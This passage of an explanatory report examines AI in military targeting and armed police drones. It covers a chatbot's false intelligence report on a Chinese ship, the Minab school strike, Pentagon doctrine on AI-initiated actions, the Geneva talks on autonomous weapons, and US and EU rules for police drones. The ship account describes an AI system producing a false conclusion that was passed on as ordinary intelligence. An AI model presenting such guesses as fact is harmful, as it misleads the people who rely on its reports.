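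When software is faulty, it matters a great deal how many mistakes operators catch. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold to 0.60 sent about 51 of every 100 drones towards civilian objects. If operators had to approve each attack and caught eight in ten of these mistakes, about 10 wrong attacks would remain, compared with about 41 if they trusted the label and caught only two in ten.

### The Chinese ship

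People caught a serious error in an intelligence report in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that it wrongly said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and produced a false conclusion, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's account.

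The analyst didn't notice, and used AI again to put the findings into the standard format. Other officials took the resulting report for ordinary intelligence. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had helped write it, and called off the operation.

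Human reviewers missed the false claim once before officials caught it. Those officials had more time than a drone operator would, and they could ask where the claim had come from. The standard format had made its origin harder to trace, because it made a chatbot's guess look like any other report. A drone's display can mislead in the same way if it labels a doubtful object "armoured vehicle" and leaves out the confidence score.

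CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common procedure for catching them. One near miss isn't enough to estimate how many mistakes go uncaught.

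### The school in Minab

Nobody caught the error before two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. People, not the missiles, chose the target, and the missiles flew to the coordinates they had been given.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American targeting records still listed it as a military site. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* relays a March New York Times report that, according to a preliminary military investigation, officers had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* recounts that Bloomberg later spoke to more than two dozen current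 and former officials. Some of them said an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database.

The officials also blamed haste and too much trust in AI. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once spent hours preparing and checking target lists, but they did much of that work in minutes with Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 sources of data. Some expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. None of the specialists responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site, and the Pentagon had cut their numbers.

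Palantir answered that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It may well be right about the software, since no published account describes a software error. The staff seem to have relied on a check that Palantir never promised to provide. The company has since added one that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

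These findings come from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had not released its own report by October, and its leaders wanted to wait until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Minab and the Chinese ship suggest that adding another person to the chain does little good if everyone looks at the same record. Someone has to compare that record with information from another source. Satellite pictures and the analyst's note contained evidence that could have saved the school. A drone operator who sees only the drone's own picture, already marked with the software's rectangle and label, has much less information.

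### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon expects people to start fewer actions themselves and to monitor more that are started by AI. Its targeting doctrine, the official guide to how American forces decide what to attack, describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person starts each action. Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished text, reports that a new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the same document, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

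The document also warns the armed forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that automation can't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. The authors call for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but the revised doctrine doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter concerns future systems. But the official did not promise that people will keep the same role once those systems arrive.

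If that future includes weapons, they would move from the approval rule to the supervision rule, under which an attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time. Warning operators against over-reliance can't give them more than 18 seconds to do so. To give them longer, an army would have to limit the number of drones each operator monitors or make the drones lock on from farther away.

Speed is one argument for more automation. Another, which some targeting experts made to Bloomberg, is that connected systems could catch errors people miss, for example by checking each proposed target against public maps and sending anything odd to a person. A check like that might have flagged the school in Minab, which was operating openly. Because the check would run before launch, people could still stop the strike if the AI found a problem.

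### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention that limits scattered mines. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists will get hold of the weapons. The principle isn't binding, and a state can satisfy it without fixing the problems it considers.

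A group of government experts then spent three years on a fuller text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, describes autonomous weapons much as the Red Cross and the Pentagon do. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement should be binding.

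States agreed on the wording but not on its effect. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations). On that reading, an army could comply with the text and still send out drones that nobody can call back.

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, which relays a Reuters report. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

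Early on 21 November the conference agreed to two more years of work. The experts are to develop an agreement by 2028 and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews reports that they may recommend a binding protocol, but no state has promised to accept one.

Supporters of a treaty argued mainly that time was short. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, had told Reuters (2026) in March that states which waited would be "overtaken by technological developments". Brazil's ambassador said much the same in November. The Red Cross stressed that these weapons are unpredictable, unlike a bullet with a known path, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the experts' text.

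Turkey opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty and preferred a document that records where states already agree. In earlier rounds the United States and Russia had argued that the existing law of war was sufficient, and American diplomats had added that autonomy might reduce civilian casualties. Campaigners doubt that these arguments fully explain the two countries' position and accuse both of wanting to be free to build the weapons.

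States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 of them backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Campaigners against landmines did something similar in the 1990s and obtained a ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out several of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

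Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed rules that include limits on an attack's duration, area and types of target, and supervision by people who can step in and switch the weapon off in time. These rules would make several of the stops in the table a legal duty.

The rules would be hard to enforce, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software. The Hindustan Times notes that inspectors could probably examine that software only by recovering wreckage after a strike. A separate safety circuit would be easier to verify, since inspectors could check for it in a drone that had never flown.

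## What safeguards apply when police use armed drones and robots?

The Geneva talks concern weapons of war, so even a binding treaty might leave police free to use machines that soldiers could not. The law already limits killing by police more strictly than killing in battle. But police have far fewer rules than militaries for testing software, partly because hardly any police drones carry weapons.

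### What police use today

By February 2026, more than 1,000 American emergency agencies, most of them police forces, had Federal Aviation Administration waivers to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, according to Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. In a typical programme, a drone takes off from a rooftop after an emergency call, navigates to the address using AI and streams video to headquarters. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* reports that this automation lets one operator fly several drones at once.

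Some police drones can also follow objects. In January, police in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, unveiled the Stalker VXE30, a fixed-wing drone with a built-in tracker, according to BGR's *A New Police Drone From Lockheed Martin Is Out*. WBRZ's *Baton Rouge Police Department says it's the first department in country* (2026) reported that the police chief said it would carry only cameras. Keeping a car in view is part of last-stage guidance, but the drone would still need a weapon and code to steer it into the car.

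No police force is publicly known to use a machine that selects people to attack. But most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and police elsewhere may attract less scrutiny. Human-piloted drones have killed people in police-style operations in other countries. In Haiti, a government task force has attacked gangs with explosive drones since March 2025, and a strike that September killed at least eight children.

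### Why a target list can't decide for police

The law of war generally lets soldiers attack enemy fighters simply because they are fighters, even when they are asleep, but police officers may not shoot a sleeping murderer.

The main international standard is the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*, which a United Nations congress adopted in 1990. Officers may use firearms against people only to counter a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must also give a warning, unless that would be too dangerous or clearly pointless. In the form of the earlier rule for drones, the test for killing someone is roughly:

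Police may use lethal force only if the person targeted poses an immediate threat to life, nothing less would stop the threat, and a warning has failed or would be dangerous or pointless.

A target list can't express any of these conditions, because it contains only kinds of object. The entry "person with a rifle" could match a plain-clothes officer, a hostage whom the gunman has forced to hold an empty weapon, or an attacker who is about to put the rifle down. A confidence score of 0.99 for "rifle" could be correct in all three cases, but it wouldn't justify killing any of them.

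The Basic Principles aren't binding, but American constitutional law also requires a judgment about the particular case. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the person poses a serious danger to others. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), it added that courts must consider everything that led up to a shooting as well as the moment of danger. Software that classifies one video frame at a time doesn't take those earlier events into account.

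The Basic Principles require reports and an independent review after a death, so an official would have to explain why the person had to die, and a score above the threshold would not be enough. This would apply even if future AI could assess the whole scene, recognize a surrender and compare alternatives, as a defender of police robots might argue, although the Principles predate such systems and don't mention them.

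False alarms are also a bigger problem for police than for an army, since almost everyone the police see is harmless. In an invented example, a gun detector watches 1,700 pupils and wrongly flags each one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a day. The expected number of false alarms in a school year of 180 days is:

1,700 × 0.0001 × 180 ≈ 31

Most schools will never have a shooting, so every alarm there would be false. In October 2025 a detector in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a pupil's bag of crisps as a gun. Safety staff cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know and reported it, and armed officers handcuffed the boy. An armed drone that acted on the first alert would have left no time for anyone to notice the mistake.

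### Dallas, San Francisco and Axon

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, police killed him early the next morning with about a pound of explosive carried by a remotely driven bomb-disposal robot. The ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group, later called this the first and only time American police had used a robot to kill. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

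The Dallas police chief said any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. Critics asked whether a cornered man still posed an imminent threat if officers could have waited. People made that judgment, and the robot only allowed them to act from a distance.

California requires police to get elected officials' approval for military-style equipment. In 2022, San Francisco police proposed a policy that would allow them to kill with robots if a threat to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed it, partly because equipment that police reserve for extreme cases tends to end up in everyday use. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy 8 to 3 on 29 November. After protests, the board banned lethal use for the time being on 6 December and sent the question back to a committee.

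In June 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, proposed a remote-controlled drone armed with a Taser to stop school shootings. It was responding to the shooting in Uvalde, Texas, nine days earlier, which killed 19 children and two teachers. Axon's AI ethics board had recently voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of such a drone. Within days of the announcement, Axon paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members resigned. The board could only advise the company, and its advice had little effect until the resignations and criticism became public.

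### Drones that confront a school gunman

*Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that eight schools in Florida and Georgia plan to test a similar idea without the Taser, using drones from Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas. The first school, Deltona High School in Florida, was to have 39 of them.

The drones are stored in boxes in the hallways. When a staff member presses a panic button, pilots in Austin fly them towards the attacker using onboard cameras and maps of the building. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a control room where one person tracks the gunman, another watches the school's own cameras, and a tactical commander works with them. The company aims to reach the attacker within 15 seconds and incapacitate him within 60. The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can also ram a person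 at 60 to 70 miles per hour, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026).

Nobody had used the drones in a real shooting when Blad wrote in May. *Photos* (Hartman, 2026) reported that the company had demonstrated them 25 times by March and expected three Florida schools to start using them that month. By May, its chief executive was promising an August start. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described Deltona as the first school to try the idea.

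People choose whom these drones confront, so the drones are not autonomous weapons, but they share some of the weaknesses of military drones. If the connection to Austin failed, the pilots couldn't help. An intruder in the control room might reach drones in several schools, and someone with access to the alert app could cause a false alarm. A careful pilot should recognise an ordinary school day on the video, but the 15-second target leaves little time to check. The company hopes to serve thousands of schools, which would make any weakness in its control room far more serious.

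### What American law allows

The main federal rule is Section 363 of a 2018 aviation law, which bans anyone from flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA authorises it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000, according to the FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019).

The ban contains no general exception for police. The FAA's *LOA A130, Authorization to Operate an Unmanned Aircraft System* (2023), a notice to its inspectors, directs requests involving "public aircraft operations", which include many police flights, to a separate office. This suggests that police can apply for permission but can't assume they have it. EFF's Matthew Guariglia told 404 Media that he didn't see how arming police drones could be legal. He is probably right if the police have no authorisation, but the FAA could grant it without a new law from Congress.

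The ban has several gaps. It covers aircraft, so it wouldn't apply to a wheeled robot like the one in Dallas. The FAA doesn't generally regulate flights inside buildings, so it has little authority over the school drones. And a "dangerous weapon" must be able to cause death or serious injury, so a siren doesn't count.

A drone that rams people is harder to classify. If it weighs half a kilogram and flies at 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, its energy is:

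½ × 0.5 × 29² ≈ 210 joules

A baseball at 90 miles per hour has about 117 joules of kinetic energy and can badly injure someone it hits in the head. This comparison uses a hypothetical drone weight, but it suggests that a drone could be "readily capable" of causing serious injury even without a payload.

Police groups want the FAA to use its power to grant exceptions. In February 2026 the Fraternal Order of Police (2026), a union with more than 382,000 members, asked the agency to set up a controlled trial of drones with non-lethal devices that incapacitate people. The Droning Company (2026) reported that a bill in Congress, H.R. 3598, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act, would create a trial of non-lethal police drones. DRONELIFE describes a bill of this kind that would allow strobe lights, speakers and targeting sensors but keep the ban on dangerous weapons.

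State rules on arming police drones and robots vary. A 2015 North Dakota law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones, such as Tasers. Ohio's governor signed a bill in 2026 that also bans lethal weapons, according to McGowan's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*. A Massachusetts bill would ban weaponised robots but let police use robots for bomb disposal and in life-threatening emergencies, as Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* explains. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts a New York bill that targets civilians with a Montana proposal that would also apply to local police.

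Where no law applies, a police department's own manual may set the limit. Gault (2026) reported in *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* that a draft manual on the New Orleans police website in June 2026 allowed weapons on drones with the superintendent's written approval. The version that took effect on 1 July bans weapons on drones, and the department says it will not arm its drones. The officials who made that change could reverse it.

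Manufacturers' promises are also weak safeguards. Skydio, a leading supplier of drones to American police, wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had got "some things wrong" and shouldn't tell the military what it can do. He was answering a question about soldiers, so his remarks don't show that Skydio plans to arm police. EFF concludes that whether police drones carry weapons now depends more on companies' ethics than on laws.

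### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to police, so recognition software that is exempt in an army drone could be covered in a police drone.

The act largely bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include an imminent threat to life. It also classes certain police tools as "high-risk", such as software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. Makers of these tools must manage risks, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and protect the tools against attacks such as data poisoning. They must also reassess a tool after a substantial modification and report serious incidents to the authorities. Most of these duties won't apply until at least December 2027, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed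 them, according to the National Law Review.

The list of high-risk police tools doesn't include weapons or the use of force. A drone that recognised a wanted man's face would be covered, but one that only recognised guns might not be, even though its mistakes could be deadlier. National law on police weapons and human rights law would still apply to both.

### Cyber safeguards, and what police lack

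American politicians have focused on where police drones are made. Ohio's new law stops public bodies from acquiring drones made by a "foreign adversary" and gives them four years to comply. Police Magazine reports that supporters of the federal Drones for First Responders Act argue that Chinese drones could give Beijing access to sensitive data. Gault writes that the Trump administration banned the sale of foreign-made drones in 2025. The ban blocked new models, but police could keep flying drones they already owned.

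Such bans can keep out a hostile supplier, but they don't protect against accidental programming errors or establish that an American replacement is secure. The flaw that exposed Unitree's robots to takeover was a design weakness that a manufacturer in any country could have introduced.

Purchasing bans may also leave police with fewer suppliers. In November, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal covering the United States and Canada. The distributor may not control software updates, but departments that buy the same model will tend to receive the same ones. If 1,000 departments each had ten such drones, one faulty update could reach 10,000 aircraft. Today such an update would mostly cause lost video or crashes, but if the drones were armed, it could also spread a targeting fault.

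Federal rules contain two better models. The first is in the FAA's 2023 notice on drones that drop burning material to start controlled forest fires. The FAA counts their ignition equipment as a dangerous weapon, and applicants had to show that it stopped dropping material when the drone lost its link or left the permitted area. They also needed approval before making any change that would affect the basis for the permit. An operator might not ask for approval if they thought a software edit was trivial, but the rule is still stricter than trusting the supplier.

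The second covers equipment that police use to stop other people's drones. According to DRONELIFE (2026), an interim federal rule requires officers to be trained and certified, and requires agencies to report their operations and use only the makes and models on a federal list of approved systems. No similar list covers armed police robots on the ground.

Federal agencies follow stricter rules than local police. The Justice Department has required a cybersecurity evaluation of its own drones since 2019, according to The Verge's *Justice Department updates drone policy to require cybersecurity evaluation* (2019). Some local forces buy from a list of drones the Pentagon has vetted for security. That vetting can reveal an insecure radio, but it doesn't test whether software can tell an attacker from a hostage.

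| Safeguard | American military | American local police |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Realistic trials, including cyberattacks | No national requirement for armed machines |
| Supplier's updates | Contracts must require approval for material changes | Depends on each contract or permit |
| Later software changes | Testing rules cover any change | No general rule |
| Public reporting | Limited by secrecy | Varies by state and city |
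| After a wrongful death | Mostly internal investigation | Possible criminal charges, lawsuits and public hearings |

Police are more publicly accountable than armies. Ohio makes flight data a public record unless an exemption applies, and California requires annual reports on military-style equipment. In August the New Orleans council voted unanimously for quarterly reports on police drone operations, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). But a report that lists flights and their purposes won't reveal a software fault unless it also covers failures and near misses. Aviation has long had such reporting, and police could adopt it before arming any drones or robots.

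Failures should also be easier to investigate in policing than in war. Police usually control the scene afterwards, so investigators can recover the drone and its logs and check its software's fingerprint against the approved one. An independent body should hold the approved fingerprints, because a department facing a lawsuit has an interest in the result.

### The case for these machines, and the reply

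Police argue that using a machine can spare an officer from danger. As the Fraternal Order of Police puts it, they can "send in a drone instead of sending in an officer". Officers can use a drone to look round a corner, talk to a gunman or delay him. Officers who aren't in the line of fire also have less reason to shoot in self-defence, so a drone might save a suspect's life as well as theirs. It might also save hostages if it gives negotiators more time.

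This argument is convincing for an unarmed drone with a camera and a loudspeaker. It is weaker for a lethal drone, because a pilot in another building lacks the legal justification of self-defense that an officer facing a gunman may have. Killing could still be lawful if the gunman was about to shoot a hostage, and a remotely controlled weapon might then be the safest means available. None of these benefits requires software to choose the target.

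Civil-liberties groups reply that even less-lethal machines will cause harm. EFF notes that the school demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and asks what happens if a gunman fires at a small, fast drone with children running behind it. It wants laws that ban police drones and robots from inflicting any bodily harm, including with pepper spray or by ramming. A ban on lethal force alone, as in Ohio, would fall short of that. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) backed a narrower New York City bill to ban armed police robots and any use of robots likely to kill.

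The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, warns that weapons could misfire, that attackers could hack the systems, and that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen. That last worry conflicts with the hope that distance makes officers calmer. Both effects are plausible, and a trial could compare them by giving trained officers the same staged confrontations in person and through a drone's camera. The confrontations would involve armed attackers, people surrendering and bystanders, in an unpredictable order. The police union's proposed trial could include this comparison using unarmed drones.
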